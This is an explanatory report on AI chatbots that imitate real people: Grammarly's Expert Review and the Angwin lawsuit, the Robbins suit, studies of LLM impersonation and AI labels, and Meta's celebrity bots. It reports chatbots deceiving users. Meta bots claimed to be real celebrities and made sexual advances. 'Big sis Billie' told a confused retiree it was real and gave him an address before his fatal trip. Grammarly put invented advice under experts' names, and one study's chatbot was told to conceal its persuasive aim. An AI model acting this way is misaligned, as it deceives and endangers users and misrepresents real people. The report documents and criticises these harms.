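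Someone who wants to leave a twin behind can deal with part of this herself. She could name a person with authority to correct it or shut it down, set a date when it ends unless her family renews it, and ask for the recordings in a format that works without the company's software. These steps would not have helped Laura, who died before anyone could have asked her.

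## Grammarly's Expert Review: advice under the names of people who never agreed

In August 2025 the writing assistant Grammarly launched Expert Review, a feature that sold advice under the names of well-known writers and scholars. Unlike Sewards and Allaire, who chose to have digital copies, these people were not asked. The feature lasted about seven months and led to a lawsuit over who may use a person's name in an AI product.

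### What subscribers saw

Grammarly corrects people's writing as they type and claims 40 million daily users. Its owner, which renamed itself Superhuman in October 2025, included Expert Review in the paid version, which was $12 a month. The complaint in *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) describes how it worked. After a subscriber submitted a draft, the screen showed "finding experts to review your piece" and then "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin", with a short biography of Angwin, an investigative journalist. Comments such as "Sharpen the opening" appeared beside the text under her name. Clicking on one opened a longer suggestion "inspired" by her, with a button to insert sample text into the draft.

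Subscribers couldn't choose their reviewers. Superhuman's chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, said in The Verge's *Confronting the CEO of the AI company that impersonated me* that the system asked popular language models who could give the most useful feedback on a draft, then had them write suggestions based on those people's work.

The models picked celebrities such as Stephen King and Neil deGrasse Tyson, and academics known mainly in their fields. Some were dead, including the feminist author bell hooks and the astronomer Carl Sagan. Super Punch (2026) quotes a user who found the historian David Abulafia among the experts less than two months after his death.

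Most of the people named didn't find out for months. In October 2025, *Grammarly Revisited* (Barker, 2025) described basic advice credited to the philosopher John Dewey, but the outcry began only when Wired reported on the feature on 4 March 2026. The Verge then found several of its own journalists in it, along with Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer. On 9 March, Angwin learned from Newton's *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will* that she was included.

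Grammarly told Newton that experts could opt out by email. Two days later, on 11 March, Superhuman announced it was disabling the feature, and Angwin sued later that day, according to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* (2026). Mehrotra apologised and called Expert Review a bad feature that few people had used, but said the legal claims were "without merit".

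### What Angwin has to prove

Angwin sued in the federal court for the Southern District of New York. She wants to represent everyone in the United States whose name appeared in Expert Review without consent, with a separate subclass for New York residents. Her main claims rely on the right of publicity, a legal right to control the commercial use of one's name, voice or likeness. The complaint makes four claims:

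| Claim | What she must show |
|---|---|
| California common law | Superhuman used her identity to its own advantage, without her consent, and injured her |
| California Civil Code § 3344 | It knowingly used her name in a product, or to advertise or sell one, without prior consent, and injured her |
| New York Civil Rights Law §§ 50 and 51 | It used a living person's name within the state for advertising or trade, without written consent |
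| Unjust enrichment, as an alternative | It gained at her expense, and letting it keep the gain would be unfair |

Consent should be the easiest point for Angwin to prove, since Superhuman doesn't claim to have asked her. It could more plausibly dispute that it used her name for advertising or trade, because the complaint's examples of her name all come from inside the tool, which people reached after they had subscribed. Angwin responds that the experts' names were central to what Superhuman was selling. The product page, Grammarly's *Expert Review*, supports her, since it promised "Feedback inspired by real experts".

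The word "knowingly" in the California statute could also be a problem for Angwin's claim. If a language model chose the names for each draft, Superhuman might argue that nobody at the company knew hers was among them. That argument seems weak, because the company designed the feature to produce real people's names. The common-law claim doesn't require knowledge, and New York law requires it only for exemplary damages, an additional award meant to punish.

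New York's two sections protect only living people, so they wouldn't help the estates of hooks or Sagan. It may also be hard to work out who belongs to the class. Mehrotra told The Verge that Superhuman had logged every interaction but hadn't tagged the logs by expert. Angwin's lawyers hope to obtain a list in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over evidence.

Federal judges have refused to dismiss somewhat similar claims at an early stage. In *Martinez v ZoomInfo Technologies Inc Order Denying MTD* (2022), the company had argued that its use of a woman's identity was exempt because it was "newsworthy". Orrick's *District Court allows state claims concerning the use of individuals’ likenesses* (2022) describes another case, about a website that used people's names to advertise paid access to their personal details. Perkins Coie's *Reface/Off?* (2023) reports a similar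 ruling against the maker of an AI app that put users' faces on celebrities' bodies in photos and videos. Such rulings allow a case to continue without deciding whether the company broke the law.

No one has reported such a ruling in Angwin's case. Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) names the judge, John G. Koeltl, but its coverage stops at the March filing. The case appears not to have been settled or dismissed as of early December 2026.

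### Selling a name and inventing advice

Angwin objects to Superhuman using her name to sell a product and to it attributing advice to her that she never gave. Superhuman would have made money from her reputation without paying her even if the advice had been excellent, and making the tool free would not have stopped it from falsely attributing advice to her.

The names mattered commercially because the advice was ordinary. When Newton submitted a colleague's report on a protest, the tool suggested opening with "sensory imagery", advice any chatbot could have given. It attributed this to John Carreyrou, the journalist who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos. Newton thinks Grammarly used Carreyrou's name because people want to write like him, not like Grammarly.

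Some of the advice given in Angwin's name was poor. She said the edits "were making the sentences worse, more complex", as quoted in LegalReader's *Journalist Sues Grammarly Over “Expert Review” AI Feature* (2026). Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice* includes one example from her New York Times essay, a rambling question about whether Meta might be using private information to "fuel its vast business interests in unseen ways".

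In *Why I'm suing Grammarly* (2026), Angwin describes another suggestion made under her name. The draft was a news article about hospital websites that sent patients' health information to Facebook. The tool proposed replacing the first sentence with an anecdote about a patient called Laura, whom it had made up, and offered a button to insert it. A journalist who published the anecdote would be fabricating news, which could end their career, and an editor who recommended it would share the blame. In her complaint, she also points out that a student who got a bad grade after following such advice might hold it against her.

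Mehrotra has accepted part of this criticism. When Nilay Patel, The Verge's editor-in-chief, read out headline advice under his name that he said he would never give, Mehrotra agreed that a person's editing style can't be recovered from published work. A finished article doesn't show what the first draft looked like, which changes the editor asked for, or why. An academic quoted in University of Ottawa's *Online writing tool Grammarly facing lawsuit over AI expert review tool* also argues that published texts leave out the judgement that makes someone an expert. Expert Review had no examples of the editing it was imitating, whereas the survey twins at least had their person's answers to hundreds of questions.

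Better data would require the expert's help. The philosopher John Kaag spent 30 hours recording his thoughts on Thoreau's *Walden* for the company Rebind's chatbot, which quotes his commentary word for word. He told *Times Higher Education* that Grammarly was using scholars' names to make AI feedback seem more credible.

A tool that edited exactly as Angwin does wouldn't embarrass her, but she would have a stronger case for being paid, because the tool would be a better substitute for hiring her.

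Her lawsuit is mainly about the use of her name. It lists the false advice among the resulting injuries but doesn't include a separate defamation claim, which might have been harder to win. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) describes how a radio host sued after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court dismissed the claim, partly because OpenAI warned users about inaccurate answers and the journalist admitted he hadn't believed this one. Bad writing advice is also much less damaging than an accusation of crime.

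### Public work, small print and opting out

Superhuman's main defence is that it was giving credit. Mehrotra argues that people who publish online want others to use their work and attribute it to them, and that attribution requires using their names. He insists this differs from impersonation.

That defence would be more useful in a copyright case. Schneider (2026) explains in *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue* that copyright law covers the copying of creative work, while the right of publicity covers the use of a person's identity. It may be lawful to learn from Angwin's articles because they are public, but that doesn't give anyone permission to sell a service in her name. Patel also pointed out to Mehrotra that the lawsuit doesn't depend on impersonation. Mehrotra makes a better point when he warns that treating every mention of a name as a commercial use would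 make it impossible to discuss anyone on a podcast. The courts will need to distinguish discussing people from using their names commercially, and Expert Review seems a fairly easy case because it wasn't reporting on Angwin or discussing her.

The words "inspired by" are only a limited defence. A commenter on Language Log observed that the phrase conventionally signals that someone hasn't authorised a product, but users saw it only after clicking on a comment that already carried the expert's name, and it was sometimes inaccurate. *Grammarly generated fake expert reviews by real scholars* describes a suggestion to be more precise about a date, supposedly inspired by a scholar's largely unrelated work on Black gamers.

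Accounts of the disclaimers differ. Mehrotra said that notices at the top and bottom of the panel made clear that the experts had no relationship with the company. Newton found a disclaimer a few hundred words into a support page, and nothing beside the journalist Kara Swisher's name to show that the advice was AI-generated. Grammarly promised in its store listing that the tool "feels like having trusted expert reviewers by your side".

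Even a prominent disclaimer wouldn't defeat the publicity claims, because telling users that Angwin hadn't agreed doesn't replace her agreement. It would help more with the false advice, since readers who know she had no part in it are less likely to blame her.

The opt-out had a similar flaw. California's statute requires consent beforehand and New York's requires it in writing, so silence can't count as permission under either. The opt-out was also almost unusable, because people had to know that they were in the tool, but Superhuman published no list and users couldn't search for a name. Kaitlyn Tiffany of The Atlantic, whom The Verge had found among the experts, pasted in many of her own articles and still couldn't get her AI version to appear. Opting out also required sending an email, so experts who had died couldn't do it.

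Companies can ask experts for permission first. PC Gamer's *First Grammarly cloned me without permission* is by a journalist who was later offered $2,000 by another AI company for permission to clone him. Superhuman itself now offers a 70/30 revenue split to experts who build their own agents for its store. An opt-in system would include fewer famous people and might have no suitable expert for some drafts. In those cases, Grammarly could give the same advice under its own name, and the user would lose very little.

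### Where citation becomes impersonation

Mehrotra compared Expert Review to a podcast host who reads someone's work and tells listeners what he thinks its author meant. Patel replied that such a conclusion clearly belongs to the host. Suppose an invented editor, Ruth Hale, has published a handbook that tells writers to open with a person. A writing tool could use her name in several ways:

| What appears on the screen | What the tool is doing |
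|---|---|
| "Hale's handbook recommends opening with a person." | Citing something she wrote, which the user can check |
| "Hale's articles often open with a person. You could try that here." | Interpreting her work and giving its own advice |
| "Hale would probably cut this paragraph." | Guessing what she would do |
| A comment labelled "Ruth Hale": "Cut this paragraph." | Presenting its own advice as hers |

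The first two are ordinary citation and criticism. They can be wrong, but a user can check them against what Hale published. The third is riskier because there is no source to check, though the user can still see that it is a guess. Impersonation begins with the fourth, where Hale appears to be giving the advice. Expert Review displayed its comments in the fourth form, and users had to click to see an explanation more like the second.

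This distinction addresses who seems to be speaking, but a company could still exploit Hale's name while citing her accurately, for example by putting it on the packaging. A tool that applies her published rules may need to mention her to explain what it does, but it doesn't need to use her name to sell subscriptions.

Anyone can also ask an ordinary chatbot to edit a draft "the way Casey Newton would", and it will do so without his permission. Newton considers Expert Review worse, but by less than he would like. A chatbot user chooses the name and knows that she is asking for an imitation, whereas Grammarly supplied names that its users hadn't asked for and charged for the result.

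### Tony Robbins and YesChat

The motivational speaker Tony Robbins had filed a similar lawsuit nine months earlier. *Tony Robbins Sues Over Unauthorized AI Chatbots* (Maddaus, 2025) reports that he sued the makers of YesChat in June 2025 over several chatbots that used his name. The site also offered bots of Stephen King, the comedian Larry David and the late film critic Roger Ebert. *AI Chatbots Replicate Tony Robbins' Protected Works, Motivational Speaker Says* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that Robbins's companies filed the complaint in a federal court in California and accused two firms of "digital, commercialized impersonation and misappropriation".

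Robbins seems to have the stronger claim that his name was used to sell a product. YesChat's users could pick a bot because it was called Tony Robbins, whereas Grammarly's model chose the experts for its subscribers. Robbins also sells advice for a living, so a bot that gives advice in his name competes with him directly. His companies also object to the use of his methods and other protected material, while Angwin's claims concern only identity. But Angwin is suing on behalf of hundreds of people, many of whom have no famous brand to protect and couldn't afford to sue on their own. No outcome in the Robbins case appears to have been reported either.

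## Experiments on chatbots that imitate public figures

Julia Angwin knew that the advice under her name wasn't hers, but a Grammarly subscriber had no easy way to check. Researchers have since tested how well ordinary people and some experts can tell an imitation of a public figure from the real person. Others have tested whether a label changes how people respond to AI-written text.

### Imitating the guests on Question Time

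The largest test drew on *Question Time*, a BBC programme on which politicians and other guests answer audience questions. *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2024) used 520 answers that 112 guests gave in 2020 and 2021. About half the guests were politicians, and the rest included business people, journalists, doctors and writers. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then answered the same questions in the guests' place.

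The researchers gave the model the question, the first paragraph of the guest's Wikipedia article, and an instruction to mimic that person in a conversational tone, using about 200 words. They didn't train it on anyone's speeches.

In June 2024, a representative sample of 948 people in the UK rated the answers on five-point scales for authenticity (how likely it was that the speaker had really said this in a debate), coherence (whether the reasoning flowed) and relevance (whether it addressed the question). The researchers told them only that the material came from *Question Time*, and revealed the AI's role at the end. Some participants saw one answer at a time, while others saw the real answer and the imitation side by side.

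The imitations scored higher on every measure. The table gives each gap as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (how much the ratings vary). For the side-by-side ratings, *d* measures how far the average was from the neutral midpoint.

| Quality | Advantage of the imitation, answers seen singly | Advantage of the imitation, side by side |
|---|---|---|
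| Authenticity | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| Coherence | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| Relevance | 1.23 | 0.84 |

If ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.66 means that a randomly chosen imitation would seem more authentic than a randomly chosen real answer about 68% of the time. This advantage was much smaller, but still present, when people could compare the two directly. The journal version, *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2026), shows the same pattern using a measure based on ranks instead of *d*.

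To test whether people would believe any answer with a name attached, the researchers gave some participants real answers under the name of a different guest, picked at random. Authenticity was 0.46 lower than for the same answers under the right name, and 0.71 lower than for the imitations. Participants therefore paid attention to who was supposed to be speaking.

This check was fairly easy to pass, though, because participants in this part of the study also saw the supposed speaker's short biography. They could notice that a trade unionist's answer didn't suit a banker without knowing anything else about either person. They were also just as confident in their ratings when the name was wrong. People who knew the speaker well gave almost the same ratings as everyone else, but there were too few of them to tell whether familiarity helps.

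### Believable answers that the speaker didn't give

Participants judged about half of the imitations to differ in content from the person's real answer, and only about a third to be similar. This had almost no bearing on how authentic the imitations seemed. The correlation between similarity and authenticity was −0.16, so imitations with different content seemed, if anything, very slightly more authentic.

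"Different in content" covers a lot, from a new example to the opposite opinion. For the journal version, Herbold and colleagues read 50 of the 255 pairs that participants had judged to be different:

| What they found | Pairs out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Both answered the question and took the same side | 16 |
| Both answered the question, which didn't call for taking a side | 5 |
| Only the imitation answered the question | 14 |
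| Only the real speaker answered the question | 2 |
| Both answered the question but took different positions | 13 |

The 13 pairs with different positions matter most for the depicted person. Extrapolated to the whole set, they imply that about 13% of the imitations gave the speaker a different position from the one she took on air, though with a sample of 50 the true figure could plausibly be between 7% and 19%. The 14 pairs in which only the model answered are a subtler problem. A politician may avoid a question because she hasn't decided or doesn't want to commit her party, and the imitation presents her as having taken a position.

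The model had only a Wikipedia paragraph and its general training, so it is more likely to have guessed from the guest's party or profession than to have found a view she was hiding. Still, one television answer is an imperfect record of what someone thinks, and a guest might have given the imitation's answer on another day.

### Polished text and live speech

The real guests were at a disadvantage because participants read transcripts of what they had said on camera without notes, while the model produced finished prose. In 404 Media's *Scientists Asked AI to Impersonate 112 Public Figures*, Herbold called the setting "a bit unfair" for this reason and said his team had expected the imitations to be more coherent.

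Herbold and colleagues found that neither length nor spelling mistakes could explain the ratings. Other features of live speech, such as sentences that change direction halfway, might still explain them. Real guests often said things like "I think", which the model rarely did. The model used a wider vocabulary and turned more verbs into nouns. It also repeated more of the question's wording, sometimes every significant word, which may have raised its relevance score.

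The coherence and relevance ratings are therefore weak evidence of skill at imitation, since almost any tidy written answer would have scored higher than the transcripts. The authenticity result is stronger evidence, because rough speech should seem more like a real debate. But participants who had no reason to suspect AI may have rated clear, sensible answers highly on every measure. A fairer test would use statements that the guests had written in advance, or transcripts that an editor had tidied without changing their content.

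Other limits make the study less relevant to chatbots. Each participant read single answers and couldn't ask a follow-up question. A longer conversation can expose an imitation that a single paragraph doesn't. AI Mark, for example, gave sensible answers about Labour policy and then wrote a dating profile. The study's model is also long out of date. Newer models probably write more convincing imitations, but these may not match people's real opinions any better, since the survey twins improved very little in fidelity from one generation of models to the next.

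### A philosopher and his imitation

In 2022 the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel, Anna Strasser and Matthew Crosby trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on millions of words by Daniel Dennett, a philosopher known for his work on consciousness. Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher* reports that they asked Dennett's permission first, agreed not to publish any of the generated text without his consent, and kept the model closed to the public.

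Dennett answered ten philosophical questions, and the model answered each one four times. For each question, participants tried to pick out Dennett's answer from the five. Someone guessing at random would get 20% right.

| Participants | Number | Average score | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett's work | 25 | 5.1 out of 10 | 51% |
| Readers of Schwitzgebel's philosophy blog | 302 | 4.8 out of 10 | 48% |
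| Members of the public recruited online | 98 | 1.2 out of 5 | 24% |

The researchers had expected the experts to get at least 80%. No expert got all ten right, and they most often missed the question about whether humans could build a robot with beliefs and desires, one of Dennett's main subjects. Still, 51% is far above chance, and the task was harder than telling one real answer from one imitation. An expert who always ruled out three of the five answers and guessed between the other two would get about 50%.

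Knowing some philosophy helped people a great deal in picking out Dennett's answers, but knowing his work in particular added little. Members of the public did barely better than chance, even though they knew that a machine had written most of the answers. This suggests that the *Question Time* participants, who didn't know about the machine, would have made some of their mistakes even if the researchers hadn't deceived them.

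Only Dennett could say whether the model had got his views right. He told Vice that most of its answers were "pretty good", that a few were nonsense or plain failures to understand him, and that he would endorse some of the best "without further ado". Readers who mistook one of those best answers for Dennett's own would still have been right about what he thought, unlike readers who picked one of the failures.

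### Plausible reasons for the wrong vote

Votes in a parliament show a politician's position more clearly than one answer on television. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) had language models play 710 members of the European Parliament and predict how they had voted on 47 proposals in 2024. Each prompt described the member and included speeches about the proposal, with names and parties removed. The model usually wrote out its reasoning, then chose to vote for, vote against or abstain.

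The researchers scored the predictions with a weighted F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and, for each kind of vote, penalises both predicting it wrongly and failing to predict it. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 0.793. Always predicting a vote in favour would have scored 0.666, because members supported most proposals. The models were best at predicting the votes of centrist and centre-left groups and worst at predicting those of far-left and far-right groups. They almost never predicted an abstention.

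The models relied mostly on the politician's party. In tests, a smaller model scored 0.681 when given only the politician's name. Adding the national party raised the score to 0.722, and also adding age, gender, birthplace, country and European group raised it only to 0.728. Relying on party is a sensible way to predict votes, because members of the same party tend to vote together, but it reveals little about a politician who disagrees with her party, which is when voters might most want to know her reasons.

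More worryingly, Kreutner and colleagues noticed that some of the written reasoning sounded plausible and included facts from the politician's life, yet supported a position that she hadn't taken in the vote. They don't say how often this happened. For a hypothetical member who grew up on a farm and voted against a limit on pesticides, a model could write that her childhood taught her what chemicals do to the soil, and that she therefore supported the limit. A reader who confirmed that she grew up on a farm might not check how she voted.

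### What a famous face adds

A celebrity's likeness can also make people judge a service more favorably. In *Celebrity-as-a-Service*, Yuan, Kim and colleagues (2026) report two experiments in which people dealt with realistic animated customer-service agents. They call these agents digital twins, but the agents copy a person's appearance, not her opinions. When the agent looked like a celebrity, people found it more capable, benevolent and trustworthy, engaged with it more, and reacted less negatively to its mistakes, even though it performed no better than the other agents.

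The celebrity effect appeared whether an AI or a human operated the agent. *Celebrity at Your Service* (Yuan, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment with a digital copy of the actor Hugh Jackman, which likewise found that people forgave mistakes more readily when the agent was a celebrity. People were more willing to use the service when AI controlled the agent, although they thought the agent was less benevolent.

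This trust is misplaced, because Jackman's face doesn't indicate whether an agent will handle a refund correctly. A customer who forgives an error because of the face may also neither report it nor switch to another company. Indiana University's *Celebrity Digital Humans in Customer Service*, which summarises the project, mentions concerns about manipulation as well as the commercial opportunities.

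People may trust a digital copy of a famous person differently when that person is an expert. *How Identity Types and Intelligence Levels of Digital Humans Affect Consumer Purchase* (Qi, Wang and Tang, 2026) found that copies of celebrities made product recommendations more effective mainly through emotional trust, while copies of experts also drew on cognitive trust, a belief that the adviser is competent. Buyers therefore seem to have a reason to follow an expert copy's advice, but the reason is good only if the advice reflects what the expert knows, and the advice from Expert Review often didn't.

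### Two ways of being misled

An imitation can mislead people into believing that the real person is speaking to them or wrote the words they are reading. The *Question Time* participants made this mistake because the researchers concealed the use of AI. A chatbot can also cause it by insisting that it is the real person, as some of Meta's celebrity chatbots did.

A user may know that she is talking to an AI and still treat its answer as the view of the person it imitates. A constituent who asks AI Mark about the Iraq war knows from its name that it is an AI, but she could easily overestimate how much its answer reveals about Sewards and leave thinking that she has learned his opinion.

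Each mistake needs a different correction. The notice "You are talking to an AI" corrects a false belief about who is speaking. The constituent already knows she is talking to an AI, so she needs to be told instead that Sewards has never given this answer.

None of the experiments on individual public figures measured the second mistake. The nearest evidence concerns political parties. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), participants talked to a chatbot that they knew was playing a Democrat or a Republican. The researchers also instructed it to agree or disagree with each participant. Most participants rated how accurately it represented that party's views at or above the midpoint of the scale, although the ratings varied with the chatbot's instructions. Many of them evidently treated it as a fair guide to what real partisans think, even though they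 knew it was a chatbot.

A party is easier to imitate than a person because parties publish their positions and the chatbot only has to get the average member roughly right. Someone who trusts a chatbot of one politician as much as a party chatbot is relying on it for accuracy about an individual, which the European Parliament models lacked.

### Whether an AI label changes anything

More than 85% of the *Question Time* participants said that any use of AI in debates should be disclosed, along with an explanation of how developers built the system. But two experiments suggest that a plain AI label would do little to reduce a message's influence.

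In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write arguments for four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Each of 1,601 Americans read one argument. A third were told nothing about its author, and the others were told that either an expert AI model or a human policy expert had written it.

Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it. On average, the arguments raised support for the policies by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the label made no significant difference. Support rose about one point less with the AI label than with the human one, and the gap between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points. Older readers, though, were less persuaded by text labelled as AI than by text labelled as human. Labels had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the argument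 was or whether they would share it.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a conversation instead of a written message. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults exchanged between two and six messages with a chatbot about one of 60 policies. The chatbot's instructions were to argue for the policy with facts and evidence, and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. The conversation itself worked the same way for everyone, and only the information around it varied:

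| What participants saw | Average rise in support, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No disclosure beyond the fact that a campaign was behind the conversation | 12.6 points |
| A prominent label identifying the content as AI-generated | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label made no practical difference, but revealing the aim and instructions cut the effect by about half. Participants who saw this disclosure also argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. They wrote slightly more messages than people who had seen no disclosure, and they didn't leave early.

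Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that the label failed because people already knew they had talked to an AI. Between 98% and 99% of participants in every group knew this, and 29.5% of those who saw no label wrongly remembered one. That can't explain the result from Gallegos and colleagues, where only 31% of people without a label thought that an AI had written the argument. Most readers there wouldn't have known without the label, yet the argument was just as persuasive with it. A better explanation for both results is that the persuasiveness of a factual argument doesn't depend much on who makes it. If a chatbot lists three benefits of paying student athletes, a reader can weigh them without caring about the author.

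For the same reason, these results may not apply to imitations. A quotation from a politician matters largely because she said it, so learning that an AI wrote it could remove most of its force. Learning that an AI wrote an anonymous argument doesn't have that effect. Neither experiment tested this difference, because neither used a real person's name or face. The customer-service experiments suggest the opposite, since a celebrity's likeness increased trust even in agents controlled by AI.

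The disclosure that reduced persuasion told participants which side the chatbot would take, how it would argue, and that it had instructions to hide its purpose. Some of the drop may have been a reaction to the secrecy, so disclosure might reduce persuasion less for a chatbot that is open about its political purpose. People may also stop noticing disclosures after seeing them many times, and the information is only as reliable as the company or campaign that supplies it.

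Warnings can also have side effects. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) tested the effect of leading people to see a chatbot as politically biased before they talked to it. Participants who got the stronger version of this treatment found the chatbot less persuasive (*d* = −0.31), but they also trusted AI chatbots in general slightly less (*d* = −0.10). A warning that makes a chatbot less persuasive does harm when the chatbot is correcting a false belief.

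### Labels for an imitation

Disclosing intent makes sense for a politician's chatbot, whose purpose is partly to win support. A notice might tell constituents that the chatbot has instructions to defend the party's policies. But this still wouldn't tell them whether the politician holds the view that it has just expressed. For that, a label would have to say where the answer came from:

- "She said this in Parliament on 4 March", with a link to the speech.
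- "This is the party's policy. She hasn't commented on it herself."
- "An AI guessed this answer from a short biography. She hasn't seen it."

A company could attach the first two labels only if its system tracked its sources. The third label would make many answers look worthless, and that impression would be fair for some of them, including every imitation in the *Question Time* study.

Nobody appears to have tested labels like these on imitations of real people. The *Question Time* material would suit this test because it already includes imitations that took a different position from the real speaker. Researchers could show these imitations to three groups, one with no label, one with a plain AI label and one with the third label above. A day later, they could ask everyone what the real speaker thinks about the issue. If the plain label worked, people who saw it would be less likely than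 the unlabelled group to attribute the imitation's opinion to the real speaker. The existing studies measured whether readers changed their own opinions or found an answer authentic, but not what they came to believe about the speaker.

Even a good label protects only the people who see it. Someone can copy one sentence from a chatbot's answer and post it as a quotation without the label. Platforms would then have to detect the imitation from the text alone. Herbold and colleagues found that an existing detector could tell their imitations from the real answers with 89% accuracy. But when imitations are rare, most of the statements such a detector flags could be real. For example, if 500 of the 10,000 political statements on a site were imitations, a detector that was 89% accurate on both kinds would catch 445 of the imitations and wrongly flag 1,045 real statements.

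## Meta's celebrity chatbots

The *Question Time* researchers told their participants about the AI after the experiment, but Meta's users got no such debriefing. In August 2025, Reuters' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* described dozens of chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp that used the names and faces of celebrities, including Swift, Scarlett Johansson, Anne Hathaway and Selena Gomez, without their permission.

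### What the bots did

Reuters reporters tested the bots for several weeks. The bots often insisted that they were the real actors and singers and suggested meeting, and they routinely made sexual advances. Bots of Swift invited the test user to her home in Nashville and onto her tour bus. When asked for intimate pictures, bots of adult celebrities produced realistic images of the celebrities in lingerie or in the bath. Reuters did not report how many bots did any of this.

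Meta had also let users publish bots of child celebrities, including a 16-year-old actor. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company's tools should not have produced any pictures of these children.

Users built most of the bots, but a product leader in Meta's generative AI division built at least three, two of Swift and one of the racing driver Lewis Hamilton. Counters on her bots showed more than 10 million interactions in total. The Annapurna Express' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* attributes that number to three bots, but the original figure covered everything she had made, including non-celebrity characters such as "Lisa @ The Library". One person can also account for hundreds of interactions. The number therefore doesn't show how many people talked to a Swift bot, but few product tests involve the public on that scale, which makes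 Stone's description of the bots as product testing hard to accept.

### A rule that depended on a label

Meta gives users a template for building chatbots that they can customise and share with the public. Meta's rules banned "direct impersonation", but Stone said celebrity characters were acceptable as long as the company had labelled them as parodies.

| Safeguard | What Reuters found |
|---|---|
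| Ban on direct impersonation | Bots often insisted that they were the celebrity |
| Parody label | Many bots had one, but some didn't |
| Ban on sexually suggestive images of public figures | Bots produced them on request |
| Removal of bots that break the rules | Meta deleted about a dozen shortly before the story appeared |

A parody normally comments on its target or makes fun of it. A bot that poses as Taylor Swift and flirts with users does neither, and users' enjoyment depends on how much it seems like her. Under Meta's rule, a bot counted as parody if it was labeled as one. The label did not affect what the bot wrote, so a user could open a chat marked "parody" and read a few messages later that he was talking to Swift herself.

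Some of the bots Meta deleted carried the label. Under the rule as Stone described it, those bots should have been allowed unless they had broken some other rule. He declined to explain the removals.

Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, doubted that the bots would qualify for the legal protection given to imitations. California's right of publicity has an exception for using a likeness to create something entirely new, and he thought these bots simply used the stars' images. Hathaway's spokesman said she knew about the intimate images and was considering her response.

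Chatbots that impersonate celebrities also put them at risk from stalkers. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who leads the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, said stalkers already threaten its members and a bot claiming to be a star could encourage people obsessed with her. An invitation to her home increases the danger even if the bot gives no address, because fans may already know where she lives. The union wants a federal law against unauthorised AI copies.

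Stone blamed the lingerie pictures on poor enforcement of Meta's policies. The company also said it was adding safeguards for teenagers. Reuters reported no change to the parody exception.

### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

Two weeks earlier, Reuters had published *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), about a man who died on his way to meet a Meta chatbot. The article drew on interviews with his family and the transcript of his chats.

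Thongbue Wongbandue was a 76-year-old former chef in New Jersey. After a stroke in 2017 he could no longer concentrate well enough to work, and by early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion. His wife, Linda, had booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away.

His first message to "Big sis Billie" on Facebook Messenger was the single letter "T", apparently a typing mistake. The chatbot began to flirt with him. During the exchange, which was only about a thousand words long, he explained that he had had a stroke and was confused. When the chatbot said its feelings went beyond "sisterly love", he suggested they wait until they had met. It invited him to its apartment, and he asked repeatedly whether it was real. "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" it replied. It then gave him a New York street address, an apartment number and a door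 code.

On 25 March, Linda and their daughter Julie tried to talk him out of the trip, though they didn't know whom he was visiting. Linda hid his phone. Their son called the police, who said they couldn't make him stay but persuaded him to carry a tracking device. That evening, while hurrying in the dark with a suitcase to catch a train, he fell near a car park on a Rutgers University campus and injured his head and neck. He died on 28 March.

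The chatbot didn't make him fall, and a man in his condition could have come to harm on another outing. But he had no other known reason to travel that night, and the transcript shows that he had doubts about whether the chatbot was real. Julie believes he probably wouldn't have expected anyone to be waiting in New York if it hadn't claimed to be.

Meta displayed a warning at the top of the chat: "Messages are generated by AI. Some may be inaccurate or inappropriate." Billie's first few messages pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" remained in small type under the name, but the profile picture had a blue tick beside it, which Meta uses to indicate that a profile is authentic. In the labelling experiments, nearly everyone who saw an AI label believed it, but nothing in those experiments contradicted the label, whereas Billie told Wongbandue directly that he wasn't talking to an AI.

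New York now requires chatbots to tell users that they aren't human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours. That might not have helped him much, because he already had a notice at the start, and such a short conversation could have ended before the next one was due. If the chatbot had answered truthfully when he asked, he would have had that information while he was deciding whether to go.

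### Where Billie came from

In autumn 2023 Meta introduced 28 AI characters, many of them connected with athletes, rappers and influencers. One, "Billie", had the face of the model and television personality Kendall Jenner and offered advice as an older sister. Jenner took part willingly and promoted the character.

These characters weren't digital twins. A Meta representative told Fortune (2023) that the public figures were like actors playing AIs, and that any resemblance was limited and mostly physical. The chatbot "Bru" had the face of the American footballer Tom Brady, but when a reporter asked about Brady's brand of snacks, it seemed not to recognize the brand and said it preferred pizza.

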